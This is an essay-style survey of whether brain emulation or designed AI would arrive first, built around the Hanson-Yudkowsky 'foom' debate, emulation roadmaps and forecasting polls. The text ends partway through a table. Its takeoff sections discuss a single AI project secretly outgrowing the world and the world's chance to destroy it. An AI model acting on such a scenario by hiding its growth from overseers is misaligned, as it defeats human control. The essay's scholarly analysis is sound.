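# Whole Brain Emulation or Designed AI as the First Route to Machine Intelligence

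## The two routes and the 2008 debate

Whole brain emulation and designed AI are two proposed ways of making a machine that can think as well as a person. An emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Designed AI is machine intelligence that people build without copying anyone's brain. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how such machines would arrive and who would control them. Hanson reasoned mostly about emulations and Yudkowsky about designed AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

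A takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from having minor effects to having dominant ones, and the debaters called a very fast takeoff "foom". Hanson expected many competitors to grow together during the takeoff, while Yudkowsky thought one project could outgrow all the others. They also had different machines in mind, which raises the question of how much of their disagreement depends on the route.

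### What each route requires

The standard account of emulation is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building software so faithful to that brain that it behaves in essentially the same way.

Sandberg and Bostrom defined the difference between emulation and simulation mathematically. Suppose a system is in state x(t) at time t, receives input I, and changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its own rule of change also matches f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A program that learned to write letters exactly like a dead author's, but by a different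 method, would simulate the author's letter-writing without emulating it. The definition is too strict for a brain copy, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic copy soon drifts from its original. They therefore suggested a softer standard, on which the copy's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

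Whole brain emulation is attractive because it requires little theory. Engineers would need to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but in principle they could learn both without knowing how the whole brain produces intelligence. They would still need to understand enough to know which data to collect and how to tell a working model from a broken one.

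Designed AI needs no scanner and perhaps no brain-sized computer, but its builders have to know what program to write. Hanson called the approach "direct hand-coding" and thought it would take a few big insights and lots of little ones. The phrase is narrower than the idea, since Yudkowsky pictured a program that would learn most of what it knew after someone switched it on. Nobody in 2008 could say how many insights were missing. Sandberg and Bostrom saw an advantage for emulation here, writing that it has a well-defined goal while AI has no clear measure of the distance left to go. That is a fair point about planning, but it does not show that AI was further away.

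Neuromorphic AI lies between the two routes. It uses principles of how the brain works without copying any individual brain, so it requires some understanding of how neural circuits compute but not a complete scan. Sandberg and Bostrom listed it among the benefits of emulation research, because partial results could contribute to pattern recognition and AI. Emulation funding might therefore produce a brain-inspired AI before an emulation, which makes it harder to treat the two routes as a race.

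### The 2008 roadmap

The report grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. IEET announced its release on 29 October 2008 in *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI*, two weeks before the main run of debate posts began. The report divides emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

The scanning that Sandberg and Bostrom envisaged would destroy the brain. Technicians would chemically preserve the tissue, cut it up and image the pieces under microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopy was the only method then able to show connections between neurons at that scale, but it reveals little about their chemical state. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that it was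 an open question whether one can work out what a synapse does from what it looks like.

Translation starts from a vast number of imperfect pictures. Software must correct distortions, fill in lost data, trace each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses and identify cell types. It must then estimate values the pictures do not directly show, such as how strongly one neuron drives another, and put them into mathematical models of neurons and synapses. The result would be a database of one person's brain that a computer can run.

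How much computing power this takes depends on how fine the model has to be. The roadmap has eleven levels of detail. At the coarsest, a model represents whole mental functions, much as a conventional AI program might. At the finest it tracks quantum interactions between molecules. The whole project rests on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, the assumption that at some level in between the smaller details stop mattering individually and a modeller can replace them with a summary. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, for which Sandberg and Bostrom gave these estimates:

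| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year at $1 million, supercomputer trend | Earliest year at $1 million, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its connections | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also currents, voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
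| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in those compartments | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The years refer to processing power, which was a tighter limit than memory. The level 5 estimate, for example, is the product of 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, and 10,000 steps per second of simulated time, which gives 10^22 operations per simulated second. Simulating a body and its surroundings would add very little to that.

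Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. Their estimates support this on the supercomputer trend. On the slower trend in ordinary computers, a million dollars would not buy enough computing power for level 5 until 2068, though a billion dollars would buy it just before 2050. These are the earliest dates at which the hardware would suffice. Progress in computers is comparatively easy to extrapolate because commercial demand drives it whether or not anyone wants an emulation. Emulation also requires handling whole brains and inferring function from images, which had few researchers and weak funding, and Sandberg and Bostrom considered this work the hardest to forecast.

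### AI in 2008 and the course of the debate

AI programs in 2008 did narrow tasks such as playing chess or mining data. The long-running project Cyc was trying to give a computer common sense by entering facts. Advocates of neural networks, which learn from examples, accused the older logic-based school of rigidity. Yudkowsky had little faith in either camp because he thought both were trying to build intelligence without understanding it. New teams typically wrote their own code and trained their programs from scratch, and Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it into a new system. According to Hanson, most veteran researchers thought human-level AI was many decades away.

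Hanson and Yudkowsky were co-bloggers and had already argued briefly in June 2008. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that keeps its inventions to itself and uses each tool to improve the next until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real example he gave was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s deliberately built tools for building better tools. The team produced remarkable software and then lost most of its funding.

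On 18 November Hanson summarized his and Yudkowsky's positions. Both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both considered emulation and hand-coding feasible ways to get there. Four days later Hanson published "Emulations Go Foom", a long scenario about the arrival of emulations, and two guest posts appeared the same day. Carl Shulman, who also debated Hanson at length in the comments, argued that a leading emulation project could pull far ahead. The economist James Miller offered another scenario, in which the first emulation might need hardware worth billions of dollars. The debate continued into December and covered the history of life, the value of shared standards and the growth of computing. On 10 December Hanson complained that he could still find little core argument to answer. Yudkowsky replied the next day with a list of his positions, without justifications.

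Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again on 29 June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion (a takeoff driven by machines that improve machines) would soon dominate a larger fraction of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the swing means very little. The motion's wording is more useful than the result because it leaves open what kind of machine the first movers would have.

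### Route, speed and concentration

The debate mixes three separate questions: which route arrives first, how fast growth is afterwards, and whether one project captures that growth.

Hanson called his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the route modest. Based on trend projections, he guessed that emulation would come first, in roughly two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought designed AI was more likely to come first because he believed people could come to understand intelligence.

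Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their reputations suggest. Hanson had looked at past jumps in growth, such as the arrivals of farming and industry, and inferred that another might take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubles every week to every month. He put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky declined to draw a growth curve. People often attribute to him a takeoff lasting a week, and he did think such speeds possible, but in his December list he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

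Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether takeoff would be local, with one project or machine outgrowing the rest of the world, or distributed, with many competing projects and the wider economy growing together. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 per cent. Both estimates are for a case in which the AI is hand-coded, its rise is sudden and the gain is confined to one machine. A low figure could reflect doubt about any of these three conditions, so the gap between the estimates does not measure only the disagreement about local and distributed takeoff.

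Most combinations of answers are coherent. Hanson expected fast change and distributed power. Shulman described an emulation project that ends up controlling everything, so someone could expect emulations without expecting power to be spread out. Speed affects concentration because a slower takeoff gives outsiders time to notice it. When Yudkowsky allowed for a two-year takeoff, Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". By then they were arguing about security, and their arguments did not depend on whether the machine was an emulation or a designed AI.

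### What "Emulations Go Foom" assumed

In his post of 22 November, Hanson wanted to know whether anyone would need to worry about a single dominant project if emulations came alone. He introduced this scenario as the one he understood best. When commenters objected, he explained that the post assumed whole brain emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence", and said that how likely this was compared with other scenarios was a matter for other posts. He believed that emulations would come first, but he did not argue for that in this post.

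So the objection that designed AI will arrive first does not refute the post, although it may make the scenario irrelevant. The same restriction limits Hanson's argument. He concluded that the leading emulation project could hardly be much more than a year ahead, partly because he could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain. That reason does not apply to designed AI, where the possible approaches are far more varied.

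It is also unclear how long emulations would remain the only machine intelligence. In the comments, Shulman asked when hand-coded AI was supposed to appear. If a society could run a million copies of a brilliant researcher at a thousand times human speed, and could experiment on working emulations to learn how minds work, he saw no reason why it should not write a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson had said only that, from his own experience in AI, redesigning minds would be very hard, though a society that rich might manage it. If Shulman was right, the period with only emulations would be brief, and Hanson's scenario would describe only the start of the transition to designed AI.

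## Hanson's case for emulation first

"Emulations Go Foom" assumed a world where emulations were the only machine intelligence. Hanson gave his reasons for expecting emulations first in other work, some of it much older than the debate. He knew designed AI well because he had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design minds.

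Hanson thought people might manage to emulate a brain within about a century, and that designing a mind could take several centuries. Nobody knows either date, but his argument requires only that emulation come first.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's 1994 article, like the later roadmap, relied on models of the brain's small units rather than a theory of how the whole brain thinks. A unit might be a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells. It has a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours, so a modeller can write a rule that predicts its next state from its present state and incoming signals. If each rule is good enough, a model of the whole brain should respond to the world much as the original person did, even without reproducing every detail.

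Hanson had two reasons for thinking good enough rules exist. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so what a unit does next depends on a limited amount of nearby information. Brain states are also stable against small disturbances, so a model with small errors should still behave like a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely.

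These are reasons to think that a suitable model exists, but Hanson conceded that it might be hard to find. The brain's stability also gives only limited protection against errors in the model, because the disturbances a brain tolerates are mostly small and scattered, whereas a mistake in the rule for one type of cell affects every cell of that type in the same way. Hanson expected early copies to fail on important details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, and thought most of them would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

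Hanson compared the idea to porting, which means moving old software to a new computer. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his later book about emulations, he described two ways to do this. A programmer can work out what the old program does and write a new one that does the same, or write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one. With an emulator, the old program runs unchanged, and nobody has to know how it works. Designed AI is like rewriting the program, while whole brain emulation is like writing the emulator. The general behaviour of brain cells corresponds to the old computer, and the arrangement of cells and connections in one person's head corresponds to the program.

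The porting comparison explains well why ignorance about thought need not prevent emulation. But in 1994 Hanson added the condition that whoever does the porting must know the programming language of the original. A programmer emulating an old computer can usually look up what each instruction does, because engineers designed and documented the instructions, and can copy the old program exactly. Neuroscientists have no such manual and must recover the "program" from preserved tissue. So the comparison shows only that emulation needs a different and perhaps smaller kind of knowledge, not that emulation is close.

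### The three technologies

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, named three requirements for emulation: fast parallel computers, detailed brain scans and models of every type of brain cell. An observer can track progress on each separately.

Hanson compared the progress of computers, brain scans and cell models in *Economics of the Singularity*, an article that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in June 2008, five months before the debate. If trends continued, he wrote, computers and scans would be fast and cheap enough in a few decades. The cell models might take longer, since emulation needs one for every relevant type of neuron part. He still expected them to accumulate, because researchers already had adequate models of some types after only modest effort, and he saw no reason why the others should be harder.

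The obvious reason is that researchers tend to start with the parts that are easiest to model. Hanson's examples of progress do not remove this worry. By December 2006, Blue Brain, a project of IBM and a Swiss university, had mapped and modelled about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses in a column of rat cortex. In 2004, a Stockholm team reported realistic behaviour from a simulation with 8 million neurons and 4 billion synapses. Both results show that computers could run large models of neural tissue, but emulation also requires a model that does what one particular brain would do.

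Hanson's timeline also changed. During the 2008 debate, he guessed that emulation was two to six decades away. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview about his book, he said that none of the three technologies was good enough yet but that all of them probably would be within about a century.

### Why designed AI looked slow

In 1994 Hanson argued from the brain's complexity that if designing an intelligent system is about as hard as understanding one, computers could match the brain's processing power long before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Software improves gradually, and he pointed out that people could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. He thought the hardware of 1994 might be enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, in which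 case only the software was missing. He described the difficulty of AI as an impression from his nine years in the field, and added that many AI researchers disagreed.

By 2008 Hanson was also discussing the problem of giving a machine knowledge. Cyc, the project to give a computer common sense, had been running for 23 years and held millions of facts, most of them entered by hand. Hanson thought Cyc might one day know enough to read for itself and then learn faster and faster, but that this was unlikely to happen soon. An emulation does not face this problem, because a scan of an adult brain includes what that adult has learned, such as a lawyer's knowledge of the law.

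The size of this advantage depends on how hard it is to give a machine knowledge in some other way. Typing in facts was very expensive. A program that could learn from existing text would get much of the same benefit without a scanner, which is what people hoped Cyc would eventually do.

### The poll of AI researchers

Hanson's main evidence for slow progress came from asking people. In August 2012 he attended a conference on uncertainty in AI, 21 years after presenting his first paper at a major AI meeting. The most impressive demonstration he saw was of a system that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 per cent of its sentences true and 7.9 per cent relevant to what mattered in the video, which he considered pretty good for such a difficult task.

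Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, then asked how far AI had come in twenty years as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. For the probability-related work he knew best, he guessed 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and added their answers to the post. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the forecasting research group AI Impacts kept updating, collects them:

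| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few conference attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not recorded |
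| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not recorded |
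| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | Not recorded |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not recorded |

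Peter Norvig also answered in 2014 but gave no percentage of his own. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. AI Impacts counts about fifteen respondents in all.

If a subfield covers a fraction p of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/p years, including the twenty already gone. That gives 400 years for 5 per cent and 200 years for 10 per cent. In 2012 Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps a great many centuries. In his talk on the book he gave a figure of two to four centuries. He thought a broadly capable AI could take even longer, since it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields rather than half of them.

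Hanson sensibly asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can draw a field's boundaries around whatever succeeded. His sample is much harder to defend. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy described the respondents as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that with such a small sample, Hanson might have happened to ask researchers in slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. She was trying to explain why researchers asked directly for a date tended to give one only thirty or forty years away.

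A larger survey in 2016 put nearly the same question to machine learning researchers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's method to both sets of answers and calculated the median time to human-level AI, counting from 2020:

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
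| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the subfield | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |

When AI Impacts asked Hanson about the gap, he pointed out that he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience does explain part of the difference, but the most experienced group in the 2016 survey had only eight members, and its median was still less than half of Hanson's. The veterans were also not obviously better judges. If most of the progress was recent, someone who arrived in 2010 would have seen rapid progress, while a veteran's average would include the earlier, slower years.

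Hanson's own data also suggest that progress was accelerating. None of the 2012 respondents noticed any acceleration, but four of those he asked between 2014 and 2016 did, and three of them dated it to the previous few years. A constant-rate extrapolation ignores both these reports and the rapid growth in inputs to research. Critics have pointed out that computing power for AI grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before the poll. At that pace, 372 more years would multiply it by about 10^56, which is far beyond any physical limit. If human-level AI needs far less computing than that, the later steps should go faster than the earlier ones.

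Hanson's case depends heavily on whose forecasts for designed AI one uses. With emulation about a century away, it would arrive well before designed AI according to Hanson's poll, slightly before it according to the eight veterans in the 2016 survey, and long after it according to the full 2016 sample. AI has since progressed much faster than Hanson's poll implied. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, AI had solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics by October 2026.

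### How firmly Hanson held the view

In his writings on emulation, Hanson sometimes claims that it will come first and sometimes only supposes it. The 1994 article presents its scenario as a supposition, starting with the title, and most of its steps begin with "imagine" or "what if". Even so, Hanson called the scenario "rather likely" in the introduction. In a footnote, he added that his advice to hold diverse assets would also suit readers who expected AI before emulations.

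Hanson made a more direct claim in the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, where he guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to stop trying to understand the mind for now and copy the brain. In his 2012 talk, he said he would not discuss feasibility or timing.

*The Age of Em* (2016) examines at book length what would happen if emulations became cheap, and it assumes that people can make them. Hanson thought the assumption reasonable. At a seminar reported on by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, he called emulations "a good guess" for the source of the next great economic transition. In the talk he said more cautiously that emulation was not obviously going to happen but was plausible enough to be worth considering. When he defended the book against critics, he argued more boldly that even if emulations took many centuries, they would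 still arrive before AI built by the usual methods.

The book gives one numerical hint of how likely Hanson thought his key assumptions were. *Book Review: Age of Em*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), quotes the passage. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if the assumptions held, and for at least 10 per cent overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures suggest a probability of about one third that they hold. The inference is loose because both figures are lower bounds, but it is more consistent with Hanson taking the scenario seriously than with his being sure of it.

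### The 2015 proposal on AI as software

Hanson planned to study the alternative, designed AI, before the book came out. In May 2015 he sent a proposal called "AI as Software Broad Analysis" to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* lists Open Philanthropy as the sponsor and a cost of $264,525 over three years from May 2016.

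The proposal distinguishes three ways human-level AI might arrive: emulations, a steady accumulation of software tools, or a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. Hanson wanted to work out the consequences of steady accumulation. In the first year he would collect existing models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how much programmers' productivity varies. In the second he would use those models to describe near-human AI and derive forecasts, and in the third he would refine and publish the results. He assumed that AI software would resemble past software in its costs and value. He also assumed that no single actor would dominate its development, so his research would not have tested whether one AI project could pull ahead.

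In the proposal, Hanson expected emulations to arrive abruptly, because a partial or nearly finished emulation has little economic value. AI software that falls short of human level is worth far more. He concluded that the transition to AI software would be easier to forecast, but the difference also affects funding. A company can sell a mediocre translation program and spend the revenue on a better one, while a team with nine tenths of a working brain model has much less to sell. This gives designed AI steadier funding, which counts against Hanson's expectation that emulation would arrive first.

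### Objections and replies

Alexander liked *The Age of Em* but thought its case that emulation would come first was weak. His main complaint was that Hanson used different standards for the two routes. Hanson acknowledged that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years, but he preferred his informal conversations to the published surveys. For emulation, he cited a few hopeful futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. This is a serious problem for a claim about which route comes first. If Hanson had asked neuroscientists how far they had come in twenty years towards modelling every type of brain cell, they might also have said 5 per cent.

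Alexander also expected AI research to speed up as the economy grew and more money went into the field. Hanson had argued in the book that extra funding usually brings much less than proportional progress, citing a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander found that the study was about government funding of agricultural research and crop yields, and added that private research often has larger effects. Diminishing returns are common enough that Hanson may have been right about AI anyway. But they would slow neuroscience too, so they do little to show whether emulation or designed AI would come first.

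Alexander also argued from history that people have usually built a technology before they understood the biology that does the same job. Engineers built cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. Hanson could answer that emulation requires copying the brain, not understanding it, which is the point of the porting comparison. Alexander replied that even slavishly copying biology is very hard. Nobody knew how much small molecules or glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) matter to its function, or whether everything important in it is local. In 2016 OpenWorm, the leading attempt to simulate a nematode worm, was still reluctant to claim that its model behaved much like the animal, while AI programs had long been beating chess grandmasters.

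Hanson did not address these points in his response, *Alexander on Age of Em*. He called the scenario's likelihood an auxiliary topic, claimed less expertise on it than on the scenario's consequences, and spent most of the post on whether an emulation society would be good. The writer Calum Chace called it dogmatic to insist that AI would produce little of interest before emulations arrived. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that it was no more dogmatic to think one event likelier to come first than to think the opposite. That is true, but it does not help anyone decide which is likelier. To people impressed by recent AI, he said he remembered earlier demonstrations that had been just as impressive for their time.

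Hanson later thought the odds were closer but still favored emulation. In an article for the news site The Blaze, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the headlines, he guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

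## Yudkowsky's case for designed AI first

Yudkowsky expected designed AI to come first because he thought people could find out how intelligence works, and that building a mind would then be easier than copying one. He took the slow progress of AI research mainly as a sign of how confused the researchers were, while Hanson took it as a sign of how hard AI is.

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky compared building a mind with building a star. People know that a star is hard to build because they know it takes a huge amount of hydrogen gathered in one place. Nobody has a similar account of what it takes to build a mind. When people can't think of a plan, they conclude that the task must be enormous, although they have learned only that they have no plan. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is hard because it baffles them, but a weaker reply to Hanson's later poll, in which he asked researchers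 how far their fields had come.

### The bird comparison

Yudkowsky's post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" (7 December 2008) recounts a conversation with a man who suggested building AI by duplicating the brain neuron by neuron, since humans are the only intelligent systems anyone knows of. Yudkowsky replied that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. A builder needs the idea of lift, the upward force of air on a wing, to see how something could fly without being much like a bird.

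Someone who copies a bird without understanding lift cannot tell which of its features matter. Feathers, flapping and hollow bones all look relevant, and if the copy fails to fly, any of its many differences from the bird could be the cause. Understanding lift would let them leave out the feathers and add an engine. Similarly, much of the activity in a neuron keeps the cell alive, and a designer who knew which processes produce thought could ignore the rest.

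Yudkowsky also thought the brain was a poor thing to copy. In 2011 he called it "a completely crap design" and cited the Wason selection task as evidence. In this simple puzzle, people have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and they reliably get it wrong. He also noted that neurons fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resources, and he doubted that people's biases harm them much in typical real choices. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the brain, it may be easier to get a copy of it working than to invent a better design.

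The bird comparison works better against loose imitation than against emulation. A complete physical simulation of a bird would fly through simulated air even if its programmers had never heard of lift. Yudkowsky accepted this. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding it:

- buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it
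- wait for the Internet to become complex enough to be intelligent
- enter a vast number of common-sense facts into a computer
- scan the brain and duplicate its parts
- evolve an AI by simulating natural selection

He thought the last two would eventually work, given enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

### Why he distrusted plans that avoid understanding

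One of Yudkowsky's reasons was safety. He argued that people who do not know how their AI works cannot predict what it will do, so they have no grounds for expecting a good outcome. This is a reason to hope such projects fail, but it is not evidence about whether they will finish first.

Yudkowsky's other reason was about forecasting. He thought that people who do not understand a problem tend to imagine hitting it with "a really big rock". An acquaintance insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as someone spent the money, but could not explain what the money would pay for. Yudkowsky compared such people to alchemists, who memorized things to do with acid and complained that the philosopher's stone was hard to make. Once chemists understood matter, the work became much easier, and they could tell which goals were realistic.

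This criticism applies very well to the plan of waiting for the Internet to become intelligent. It applies less well to emulation, because its supporters can explain why a faithful enough model of the brain's parts should work. They have working brains to study, whereas alchemists had no philosopher's stone to examine. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the scanning resolution and computing power an emulation might need, though their estimates covered a wide range.

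Yudkowsky was in a similar position, since his own plan depended on insights nobody yet had. He claimed to have learned a great deal about intelligence but admitted to gaps. Yudkowsky (2006) opens a chapter on AI, drafted for a book on global catastrophes, by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Someone who takes that warning seriously should be slow to predict when the understanding will come.

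In *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, a reader challenged the premise that builders need to understand what they build. The reader pointed out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. Language models have since become the leading example. The objection is a good one, but the engineers who train these models do understand the training procedure, and the AI Yudkowsky planned would also have learned most of what it knew. The dispute is therefore about how much of a mind its builders must understand before they can leave the rest to learning.

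### "A mass of details"

Hanson replied to the post in a short comment that insight is powerful, but that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and nobody can master them without mastering the details. He said that anyone who hopes for powerful insights in AI should ask how often such insights occur and how many more the field needs, and he did not find the record encouraging.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was conflating two questions, whether a compact theory of intelligence exists and whether any group is likely to find it in a reasonable time. The distinction is useful but does not help Yudkowsky's case much, because slow progress is mostly evidence about the second question, and which route comes first depends on the answer to that one. Hanson could accept that a compact theory exists and still expect someone to copy a brain before anyone finds it.

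The next day, Yudkowsky wrote that he had worn himself out on a walk, asking how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He knew that much depended on the answer. He and Hanson were still arguing about it in 2011. Hanson compared intelligence to New York, a city made great by thousands of small things rather than any single part. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. One of Hanson's examples was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He attributed its success to combining many small contributions.

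If Hanson was right, emulation has an advantage because a scan copies the details too. But a program that learns well can acquire many of those details itself, so its designers need only enough insight to write the part that learns. Yudkowsky's argument about the genome suggests this part could be small.

### The size of the genome

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the genome holds about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that at least 90 per cent of this is almost certainly junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the entire body, of which the brain is only one part. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with the operating system Windows Vista, though it uses its complexity far better.

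He also argued from the slowness of evolution. If two parents have sixteen children and the population is stable, only two of the sixteen survive to reproduce. Selection has halved the number three times, which amounts to three bits of information per generation. He cited a rough limit of one bit per generation. At that rate, with twenty years to a generation, the five million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split leave room for about 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. Selection therefore cannot have added a very long program to the brain in that time.

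Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based this on the size of the genome, the brain's modest number of distinct areas and his reading in cognitive science. He was sure that the number was not one or a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred. He described this as one of his more intuitive arguments, and the genome does not really support such a precise figure, because there is no way to calculate a number of insights from its size in megabytes.

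The argument also covers only the design a person is born with. At level 4 of the Sandberg and Bostrom roadmap, a working brain model takes 8,000 terabytes, about a hundred million times 75 megabytes. Much of the difference may be repetition or noise, but some of it is what the person has learned. In December 2008, Hanson made the related point that a baby's genes determine which patterns it looks for, and its parents then direct its attention and simply tell it a great deal. Yudkowsky expected his AI to start with much less built-in information than a baby has and to rely more on learning.

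A short program can also be very hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 32 bytes, but nobody can guess it. Yudkowsky himself said it was a shock that something so simple could be so powerful and so hard to understand. The genome also does not contain a complete description of a brain. It directs growth inside a living cell, where physical and chemical processes determine much of the result, and a programmer would have to replace whichever of those processes matter for thinking.

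The genome's small size gives some reason to think that a designer need not write out everything an adult knows. This counts against Hanson's picture of AI as an endless list of details, but it does not show that people will find the short program soon. A small genome also slightly favors emulation, because it limits how many different rules brain cells can follow, and an emulation project has to learn those rules.

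### Making an emulation cheaper

Yudkowsky's sharpest objection to Hanson was about what happens after the first emulation works. In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson had assumed that the first project would begin with as much detail as it could afford. It would then work mainly on making the emulation cheaper, by trying many simplifications and checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily before further savings became hard to find.

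Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could make emulations much cheaper without understanding how they think. He wrote that claiming you can make an emulated bird thousands of times more efficient while still not knowing how it flies is much stronger than proposing to emulate the whole bird. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it mad would know enough to improve its mind, and probably enough to write a designed AI. If so, Hanson's long period of ever cheaper emulations could not happen, because the knowledge needed to make them that cheap would lead to designed AI first.

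Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings from a first emulation that would probably be far too detailed. He thought the roadmap agreed with him. Its estimates do leave room for large savings:

| Change in the model | Reduction in computing power |
|---|---|
| Stop tracking chemical concentrations (level 6 to level 5) | 1,000 times |
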